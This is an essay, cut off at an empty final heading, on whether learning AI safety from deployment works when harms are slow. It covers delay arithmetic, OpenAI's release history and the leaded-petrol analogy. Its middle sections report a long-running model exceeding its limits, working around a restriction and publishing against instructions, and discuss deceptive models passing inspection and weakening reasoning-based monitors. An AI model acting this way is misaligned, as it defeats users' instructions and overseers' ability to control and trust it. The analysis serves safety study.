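# Delayed harms and the strategy of learning AI safety from deployment

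## How learning from deployment works and what delay does to it

*Iterative deployment* is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using the experience from each release to make the next one safer. A developer releases a model, watches what goes wrong, fixes the problems and applies the lessons to a more capable successor. Most engineering works this way, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adopts it as a principle for AI.

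Learning from deployment depends on failures appearing soon enough for someone to act on them. Many do, but some harms may take months or years of use to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Some people think the method works despite this. Others think that slow harms make it fail, that faster monitoring can solve the problem, or that developers have to roll models out more slowly. Much of the dispute is about what takes up the time between a release and a repair that works.

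### One turn of the loop

The steps are easy to see when the cycle is fast. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long stretches. The company's staff had begun using it under monitoring, and it took actions that its users had not approved and the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole working session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones, and OpenAI restored limited access.

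That example covers the full loop of release, use, harm, detection, attribution, repair, and a check of the repair. It went quickly because the evidence was in the session logs as soon as things went wrong, and it was clear which model was responsible. When a harm is delayed, almost every step takes longer.

Delay is measured from a model's release. The *release interval* is the time between a developer's consecutive model releases. A *superseded model* is one that its developer has replaced with a newer one, even if the old one is still available.

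Once people start using the model, some of them come to harm. An *acute harm* follows from a single identifiable output or action, such as a wrong dose or a deleted file. A *cumulative-exposure harm*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, comes from repeated use, though each output may look acceptable. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, point out that a long run of affectionate or flattering replies can be harmful even when each reply is benign, and that the outcome depends on circumstances in the user's life that no monitoring system can see.

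*Latency* is the time between the use that causes a harm and the moment the harm becomes visible. *Planning and Conducting Clinical Research*, a guide for medical researchers, separates the induction time, which runs from sufficient exposure to the start of a disease, from the latent period, in which the disease exists but does not show. Latency as used here includes both. During that time harm accumulates unseen, so a count of visible cases understates the damage. *Committed harm* is all the harm that past use has caused, including harm that is not yet visible. HIV shows a similar delay. AIDS takes about ten years to develop after infection, according to *Estimating the incidence and diagnosed proportion of HIV infections in Japan*, so a count of new AIDS patients mostly reflects infections from a decade earlier.

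*Detection lag* is the time from a model's release to the recognition that it causes a harm, including latency. Even when a harm is visible, someone has to notice it and report it. A developer's automated monitors scan prompts and replies, but much of what happens to a user appears in neither. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and then depend entirely on reports from the people affected. Faults in generative AI cloud services leave traces in the systems themselves, yet the paper cites a finding that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in those services. The European Union's AI Act gives companies 15 days or fewer to report a serious incident, but they can report it only after someone notices it.

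Public incident databases also add a delay. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving cars, even though a car crash is a clearly discrete event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that slower harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event for anyone to report, so the databases probably under-count them.

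*Attribution* means establishing which model version or product feature, if any, caused a harm. Investigators need the conversation logs and records of what the developer changed and when. Participants in workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025 were unsure how far attribution was possible. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records that one participant asked whether there is "some way to backtrack" once harm arises. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a person whose trouble took eighteen months to build up may have talked to half a dozen versions.

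Recognising a harm does not repair it, either. The best long record comes from medicine. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced when doctors first reported each drug's side effect and when a country first withdrew the drug. For drugs launched after 1960, the median wait from launch to first report was four years, and the median wait from first report to first withdrawal was another three. Earlier reports did not bring faster withdrawals. (The sample holds only drugs that somebody eventually withdrew, so harms that nobody ever traced are missing from it.)

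The developer then has to check that the repair worked. This can be quick for misbehaviour within a single reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave, then repeat the measurement on real conversations after release. For GPT-5.4, this showed one large forecasting error, a misbehaviour that occurred about 35 times per 100,000 when the forecast was fewer than 2. Checking takes longer for a slow harm. Cases caused before the repair keep surfacing for a full latency period after it, so the count of new cases during that period looks much the same whether or not the repair worked.

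### Delay is not rarity, concealment or catastrophe

Delay is easy to confuse with rarity because both let a harm escape the tests a developer runs before release, but the remedies differ. A test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day, so a failure that never occurs in testing can still occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, measuring how the highest of these probabilities grow with the sample, and extrapolating to larger numbers of queries. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse forecasts. Williams and colleagues likewise treat coverage as largely a matter of simulating enough conversations, provided the audit is sensitive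 enough to detect the misbehaviour in them.

Adding users to a trial makes a rare harm easier to detect only if the harm appears before the trial ends. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000 per year. If the harm appears immediately, a year-long trial with 30,000 users has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the harm takes eighteen months to appear, the same trial will find no cases, even with 30 million users.

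Concealment also breaks the loop. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings of its answers has the same effect, because it rewards faults that the raters fail to notice. A deceptive model that behaves well to pass inspection is a more extreme case. A hidden fault can stay hidden for as long as people keep checking the same things, so time alone may not expose it.

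A sudden catastrophe gives clear feedback, but too late for anyone to use it. Wentworth argues that if capabilities jump sharply, the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try, because there may be no second try. His example of a delayed harm is leaded petrol. People did eventually see the damage, but a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to detect it. These categories overlap in practice, and the arithmetic below is for harms that are both slow and rare.

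### A simple model, with invented numbers

Suppose N people use a model, and their use causes h harms per user-year. Each harm becomes visible after a fixed latency L. People report a share q of the visible cases, and the developer recognises the problem after k reports. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real product.

Harms occur at a rate of Nh per year from the first day, but none is visible until time L. From then on cases surface at Nh per year and reports arrive at qNh per year, so k reports take a further k/(qNh) years. The detection lag is therefore

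T = L + k/(qNh)

and the harm committed by that time is the yearly rate multiplied by T:

NhT = NhL + k/q

Now let N be 10 million, h one in 10,000, L a year and a half, q 5% and k 25. The model causes 1,000 harms a year. Once they start to surface, 50 are reported each year, so the 25th report arrives after six months. T is therefore 2 years, and by then the model has caused 2,000 cases. Of these, 500 are visible, and the other 1,500 will come to light over the next eighteen months even if the developer shuts the model down immediately. If the developer releases a model every three months, it recognizes the harm eight releases later, and would need to wait six more release intervals before the count of new cases could confirm a repair.

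The 5% figure is low but has precedents in medicine. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* repeats a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report only 5–10% of adverse drug reactions. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which about 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. The reporting rate may be even lower for chatbots, because their users usually have no clinician nearby whose job includes filing such reports.

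Changing one number at a time gives the following:

| Case | Detection lag | Releases later, at one every three months | Harm committed by recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 2 years | 8 | 2,000 |
| People report 10% of cases, not 5% | 1.75 years | 7 | 1,750 |
| People report every case | just over 1.5 years | 6 | 1,525 |
| 1 million users, not 10 million | 6.5 years | 26 | 650 |
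| A warning sign appears after 3 months, not 18 | 9 months | 3 | 750 |

Better reporting reduces only k/q, the harm that accumulates while reports come in. In this example, three quarters of the total is NhL, the harm that accumulates before there is anything to report, so even with perfect reporting there would still be 1,525 cases.

A smaller rollout reduces NhL but lengthens T. With a million users, only 150 cases build up during the latency, but reports then arrive at five a year and recognition takes six and a half years. Far fewer people are harmed in total, but each user's risk is more than three times as high because exposure lasts so much longer. However small the rollout, at least 500 cases occur by the time of recognition, because the developer needs 25 reports and there are 20 cases for every report.

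*Learning by doing* means finding out about risks by expanding use of a technology, and *learning by waiting* means finding out about them as time passes at a fixed scale of use. Expanding use shortens k/(qNh) but not the delay L, which has to pass however many users there are. Meanwhile, the larger user base adds to the harm that nobody can see yet.

A *leading indicator* is the only one of these remedies that can reduce L. It is an early measurement, such as of a model behaviour, used to predict a later harm. Akpinar and colleagues built detectors for eight such behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. Software can scan replies for these behaviours from the first day, so the low reporting share also matters less. But the indicator has to actually predict the harm. Akpinar and colleagues chose behaviours with a plausible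 pathway to psychological harm, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated prediction. If the behaviour does not precede the harm, L stays at eighteen months and the gain in the table's last row disappears.

The model's assumptions do not all err in the same direction. A single fixed latency is too pessimistic, since some people will show harm early. The general form replaces L with a distribution of latencies. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* describes how epidemiologists use this form in reverse to estimate past HIV infections from later AIDS cases. If latencies follow an exponential distribution with the same average of eighteen months, recognition comes after about 17 months instead of 24, with about 1,400 cases committed. However, an exponential distribution puts many cases in the first few weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a harm that needs long exposure.

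The model also assumes that every report is attributed to the right cause. If investigators can link only half the reports to the AI model, the effect is the same as halving q. T rises to two and a half years and committed harm rises to 2,500. Twenty-five reports might be enough to establish the cause of a strange new symptom, but they are far too few for loneliness or depression, which are common among people who have never used a chatbot. A developer who sees only the reports also cannot infer the harm rate from them, because they arrive at the combined rate qNh. As Abraham and colleagues say of incident databases, a rise in the count may mean more harm per use, more use, or more reporting.

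Of the assumptions, constant use fits least well with frequent releases. Suppose every user moves to a successor after three months, and the successor happens not to share the fault. The old model will have caused 250 harms in all, which produce 12 or 13 reports if 5% are reported. That is fewer than the 25 needed for recognition, so nobody recognises the harm. If the successors do share the fault, reports keep coming, and recognition after two years is possible again, provided someone adds up the reports across versions.

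## The case for learning from deployment

People who defend iterative deployment accept that some failures will reach users. They argue that a developer can learn some of what it needs to know only by deploying its systems. OpenAI has made this case publicly for years, and its reasons have changed over that time.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. The company worried about malicious uses, so it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger ones followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

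The gaps between releases produced findings. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cited a Cornell University survey in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. People had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious, and that misuse of the third version could still change its plan for the fourth. By November it was less worried. Readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the small difference as a reason to publish. The company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

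Most of these findings came from experiments that OpenAI and its partners ran between releases. Only the finding of no misuse came from watching what people did with the model. The GPT-2 release is therefore good evidence that a pause between versions gives researchers time to work, but weaker evidence that deployment uncovers harms.

The evidence gets better after June 2020, when OpenAI began offering access to its next model, GPT-3, through an online service. The company could now watch how customers used the model and cut off their access. It had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not foreseen some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common. Examples include spam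 for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

OpenAI also found that one of its safeguards was poorly targeted. It had capped the length of generated text because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer outputs with a small number of customers, the cap turned out to make little difference to policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. Defenders of the method have in mind cases like this, where use by real customers corrects a reasonable theory about misuse.

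OpenAI had much less success with effects that build up outside the conversation. It had run several internal studies of social impact, which "often raised more questions than answers", and it lacked a good understanding of its models' net effect on jobs. OpenAI also asked what kinds of safety incident it might still be failing to detect.

### The "continuous world"

In 2023 OpenAI turned this practice into a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". By deploying weaker systems first, OpenAI hoped to avoid situations in which people have only one chance to get things right. That April, *Our approach to AI safety* added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and described releasing each system to a steadily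 wider group. OpenAI still saw a need for testing before release. It had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release, and said that later systems might need longer.

The March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* explained why OpenAI thinks deployment helps safety. OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. In that "discontinuous" world, developers can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

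The argument depends on how closely one system resembles the next. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thinks iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes between them. Trager pointed out that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

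### Brundage's objection

OpenAI's 2025 post cited GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" the company showed when it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagreed. He does not oppose learning from deployment, and was the first author of the 2022 lessons. Nolan reports that Brundage called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also said that none of the caution was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

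The record from 2019 mostly supports him. OpenAI published what it learned at each stage and said that new findings could change the plan. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the announcement of the staged release to May 2019, about three months after OpenAI first withheld the full model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, also told MIT Technology Review that a field able to build AGI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. That sounds like the practice run described in 2025, although a person can practise for AGI without expecting it to arrive in one jump.

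Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and otherwise favoured shipping. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Slow harms make the problem worse. In the previous section's example, nobody sees a case for eighteen months, and a developer that followed a rule of stopping only on strong evidence of imminent danger would keep releasing models throughout that time.

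In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers take proper precautions and also use deployment to work out when to stop. But he defends the caution over GPT-2. He argues that nobody knew in 2019 what the full model would do once anyone could download it, and that we know only in hindsight that nothing much happened. He would allow faster releases for developers that keep their models on their own servers, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

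Keeping a model within a hosted service isn't always easy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release it in stages. The model's weights, the learned values that let anyone who has them run a copy, leaked 12 days later.

### The premises, taken separately

OpenAI's statements combine four claims that could be true or false independently: tests can't anticipate real use, mistakes do less harm while models are weak, society needs time to adapt, and failures show up early enough to inform the next release.

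The claim about tests has the most support. GPT-3's customers surprised OpenAI, and so did the long-running model discussed below. These surprises show that a developer needs to observe some real use, but not how much. GPT-3 began as a private trial with few users.

The claim about stakes was easy to accept in 2019 but is harder to accept now. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still described people working out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He doubts that any lab can responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hopes that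 voluntary slowdowns will become common.

OpenAI's policy has moved the same way. In August 2026, after a security incident and signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of development to new safeguards. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In November, *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These changes fit OpenAI's 2023 statement that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and they mean that it now relies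 less on discovering problems after release.

Giving society time to adapt is a reason for gradual release even if the developer learns nothing. A series of moderately better systems gives legislators, schools and employers more warning than a single large leap. But how much time they get depends on the interval between releases, which OpenAI has been shortening. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up with this "faster cadence". A release can also speed up development of the technology people are adapting to. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off interest and investment in language models. And people can adapt only to effects they can see, so gradual release doesn't help them adapt to a harm that is still latent.

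The feedback loop depends on failures appearing in time, and OpenAI has said the least about this. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on a model's social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years". Each stage of the GPT-2 release lasted about three months, which is long enough to survey whether readers believe a fake article but too short to learn whether a year of daily conversation makes someone lonelier.

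Trager's condition has both a drawback and a benefit when harms are delayed. If a developer releases small changes often, it can easily tell which change caused a quick failure, but it has little time to watch each version. But when successive versions barely differ, a lesson that arrives late still applies to the model people are using. A late lesson is least useful when the models have changed a lot in the meantime. It may then concern a system nobody uses any more, and the developer may get it only after mistakes have become more harmful. A long enough delay therefore also weakens the argument that mistakes do little harm while models are weak, because the developer no longer learns from them at that stage.

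### A failure that left a record

OpenAI's best example of the method working is the long-running model described in the previous section. OpenAI published its account on July 20, 2026. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle. The new one often kept trying, sometimes in ways that broke its limits. A single step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI's tests, which dated from models that worked for shorter stretches, missed this.

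After the pause, OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. It trained the model to correct this weakness, and the model then stayed within its instructions for longer. The new monitor could halt a session and alert the user, who could inspect what had happened and decide whether to continue. OpenAI also found that improving the model's results on tests built from the real incidents made it behave more safely in actual use. OpenAI published its account several weeks after access was restored, and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time.

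This strongly supports the claim that real use reveals things that tests miss. It also shows that a developer can learn from a very small deployment. The users were OpenAI staff, and the company could stop all of them at once.

It is much weaker evidence about slow harms, because these failures showed up in the logs immediately. In one case the model wrote, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was working around a restriction. That case resembles cumulative-exposure harm in that acceptable steps added up to an unacceptable result. But the steps came within hours or days, inside a single session that software could review from start to finish, while dependence on a chatbot may take a year of separate conversations to develop.

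Stopping the model did not undo everything either. In one episode, it posted a research result on a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the result and built on it. This caused no harm because the result was useful.

A record also helps only if somebody reads it in time. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported in October on cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months later. By then the company had begun to report such cases more systematically, having published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September with six reports covering the previous six months. So even acute failures can go undiscovered or undisclosed for months, and detecting them may get harder. Pachocki writes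 that OpenAI's ability to rely on models' written reasoning for monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places closely monitored internal use between sandboxed research and public release. This stage is suited to catching failures that appear within weeks. To find a harm that takes eighteen months to appear, OpenAI would have to keep the model in-house for that long, and its staff may not be the people most at risk.

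### What defenders can say about slow harms

The best argument for learning from deployment, even when harms are delayed, is that nobody learns about the long-term effects of a product that nobody uses. If a harm takes eighteen months of use to appear, some people have to use the product for eighteen months before anyone can see it. Postponing the release by a year postpones the discovery by a year, unless the developer learns something else in the meantime. OpenAI argues similarly in a passage of its safety framework, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, that safety work has to keep pace with innovation, so "we cannot simply do less". The economist Joshua Gans has developed a formal version of the argument, in which learning through adoption generally favours adopting sooner.

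This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait until the long-term effects are known. It doesn't justify releasing to everybody at once, because latency doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose the developer in the previous section's example gives the product to only 100,000 people and follows them closely enough to find every case. The product harms ten of them a year. The first harm becomes visible after eighteen months and the 25th about two and a half years later, so recognition takes four years, and by then the product has harmed 40 people. With ten million users and 5% reporting, recognition took two years and the product harmed 2,000.

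A defender can fairly say that the wide release produced the answer in half the time, and that millions of people benefited from the product in the meantime. But getting the answer two years sooner meant that 1,960 more people were harmed, few of whom would have known they were part of an experiment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, had something like this in mind when he told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public".

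In an essay on worlds where iterative design fails, Wentworth argues that people will probably succeed wherever trial and error works, so most of the danger lies where it doesn't, and safety researchers should concentrate there. Some who favour iteration reply that this treats whether trial and error works as settled, when people's choices partly determine it. Better containment, better tools for seeing inside a model, and better rules for running the tests all make trial and error more likely to work.

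Supporters of this strategy also have an answer to the problem of concealed faults, which they borrow from statistics. A researcher who tests enough hypotheses will find one that looks true by chance, so statisticians demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Similarly, a developer could examine a model more closely after each round of correction. The developer could also keep some tests entirely out of training and abandon the whole process if the model failed one.

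Even if iteration looks unsafe, making it somewhat safer may be more promising than trying to get everything right at the first attempt, because scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments. Trial and error may be impossible with a sufficiently powerful AI, whatever anyone does now. But nobody knows that it is, and it would be odd if none of the many proposed measures helped at all.

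This argument is about AI that might escape human control, and only part of it applies to slow harms. A developer can't make emotional dependence develop sooner, but it can lengthen the time between releases, keep records of which model versions each user used, follow a group of users for several years, and look for leading indicators. Without such follow-up, a wide release exposes many people to possible harm and yields little evidence.

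## The case that slow harms defeat trial and error

People who think slow harms defeat iterative deployment accept that developers learn from it, but they argue that the lessons about slow harms come too late to use. Some problems become noticeable only after many people have used a product for a long time. By then, people and businesses depend on the product, and the developer has built newer systems on the same design. The fix then comes after most of the damage, or not at all.

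When a fix comes late, learning from deployment has allowed a lot of harm, but the strategy fails only if the fix never comes. Leaded petrol, the main historical example, was fixed late, so anyone who expects the strategy to fail outright for AI needs a further argument.

### Leaded petrol among Wentworth's examples

John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes several ways trial and error can fail, and most of them, such as hidden faults and sudden jumps in capabilities, do not involve delay. Wentworth also worries about questions nobody thinks to ask. He imagines having an AI design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. It works, he shares the plans, and people realise only later that anyone can turn the design into a bomb, which the AI would have told him if he had asked.

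Wentworth offers leaded petrol as a historical analogue of the generator. One good question would have exposed the generator's danger on the first day, but he says the harm from leaded petrol took too long to appear for a laboratory test to catch it. That makes petrol his clearest example of a slow harm, since it can be explained without deception or a sudden jump.

Wentworth argues that a slow harm could make people more stupid or aggressive over decades, and so make possible whatever finally killed them. This is his reply to the objection that people would notice anything dangerous enough to threaten the species or, as he puts it, "Dead bodies draw attention." Lead is a smaller-scale example of such a harm. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* summarises evidence that childhood exposure lowers IQ and increases impulsiveness and aggression. Wentworth doesn't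 think his particular story is likely, but he thinks a gradual path to extinction is possible, and that trial and error is bad at fixing problems that take decades to show.

### What people knew about lead, and when

Engines in the early 1920s suffered from "knock", a premature ignition that wastes fuel and damages the engine. Sutton recounts in *Chemistry World* that Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, announced in December 1921 that traces of lead prevented it.

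Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history for the European Environment Agency, that warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The head of the service asked General Motors whether it had considered the risk, since lead poisoning often builds up from tiny daily doses. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

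In 1924 about a dozen workers who made the additive for leaded petrol died, some after hallucinating, and New York State banned the fuel. At a national conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. But Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to the manufacturer, said that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings, and since it had revealed none, he considered the fuel safe.

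The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and urged the Public Health Service to run long-term studies. The service never ran them, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for all the research on it.

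Wentworth is therefore right about how long recognition took, but only partly right about why. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence that low-level lead lowers IQ to 1979, more than half a century after the additive went on sale. The harm appears sooner than that. Needleman's study, published that year, compared the lead in children's milk teeth with their intelligence and behaviour, and children start losing those teeth at about six. Researchers who began following children in 1926 might have had suggestive results by the mid-1930s, although their measurements would have been cruder and lead paint would have made the additive's effect harder to isolate. Most of the remaining delay came from the lack of independent research.

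The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, did look for harm but misread what he found. He compared workers who handled the additive with men who did other jobs in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group had probably breathed the fumes too. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them as well. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed the flaw in this reasoning. His group used evidence such as ancient mummies and Greenland ice to show that modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Even the farmers were contaminated. By then hardly anyone was left to serve as an unexposed comparison, so researchers needed a record from before the exposure began.

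The correction owed a good deal to luck. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new air pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973, six years before the convincing evidence on IQ. In Europe, a British health campaign happened to coincide with German alarm about dying forests, which made converters urgent there too. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the passage on Europe in Needleman and Gee's history, wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead. The United States finished removing lead from petrol in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

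### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general pattern in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

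Petrol fits the second half of the dilemma well. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained the lead additive. A year earlier the Federal Trade Commission had ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. Commercial success made the harm harder to discover and to stop. When the EPA finally acted, the manufacturers sued. The industry advertised that unleaded petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. In Germany, which cut lead early, the economic cost seems to have been insignificant. Control was slow, but it cost much less than its opponents had claimed.

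The first half of the dilemma fits leaded petrol less well. In 1925 several experts already knew enough to recommend caution, and other countries were using alcohol blends to prevent knock. The conference went wrong when industry representatives persuaded it that health scientists had to prove leaded petrol was dangerous. The scientists thought the industry should have to prove it was safe. Miles Brundage made a similar complaint about the burden of proof in OpenAI's 2025 safety post.

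Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of environmental regulation. Parson, a professor of environmental law, concludes that history refutes the extreme version, in which societies can never control a technology's risks. Regulators usually fall behind and then catch up. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. But Parson counts this as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or changes irreversibly in the meantime. He finds risks hardest to manage when scientists have only just identified how the harm comes about, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is hard to define. He gives AI as an example of a technology that is hard to define, and emotional dependence on a chatbot is plainly a harm that depends on how people respond.

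A developer can withdraw a hosted AI model in a day, whereas removing lead from petrol meant changing refineries and waiting for old cars to leave the road. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision the "control cost", which may be low for a single model version. It is higher for what versions share, such as a training method, a memory feature, or users' habit of confiding in an assistant. A developer that replaces its model every three months may leave all of these in place.

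### Why slow harms from AI are easy to overlook

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make an argument about AI that resembles Henderson's prediction about petrol. Their "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that people underestimate harms that build up over a history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but over many sessions the assistant may keep endorsing the same account and learn which explanations the user accepts, until the user finds it harder to consider any other.

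Li and colleagues attribute the neglect to problems of visibility, attribution and measurement, and all three appear in the history of lead. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of independent judgment is harder to see because it may leave no clear record. With lead, the workers' deaths in 1924 made headlines and helped to temporarily halt sales within about seven months, while children's lower IQs attracted no such attention for decades.

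Harm is hard to attribute to an assistant because users often have problems of their own. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to it, the person may be using the assistant because they are isolated, or both. The lead industry exploited a similar ambiguity by blaming paint and poverty for children's lead poisoning.

A change in a person is harder to measure than a single output, which a tester can score by a fixed rule. Researchers have to decide which outcome matters, over what period, and compared with what. An average may hide a harmed minority, but a careless search through subgroups can produce false findings. At the 1925 conference, Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, objected to a cruder mistake, the industry's practice of judging the hazard by counting deaths, which left out survivors' disabilities.

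Li and colleagues warn that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. Hayhurst's argument from 27 months without poisonings had the same weakness, since neither kind of evidence could have revealed the harm in question.

They also say that repeated use is not itself a harm, noting that repetition helps people learn and citing research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Anyone who alleges harm has to specify a bad outcome and investigate whether use contributes to it. The comparison with petrol can mislead here, because in 1925 everyone knew that lead was a poison and the dispute was about the dose. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that long conversations with a chatbot are bad for people in general. The paper's example of the distrustful user is hypothetical, as its authors acknowledge.

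They also answer the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay useful products. A tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a persistent personal adviser, and developers could try reversible safeguards while better evidence comes in. On this view, developers can learn about slow harms from deployment, but they have to study users over time as well as the system's outputs.

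### Failure that nobody discovers

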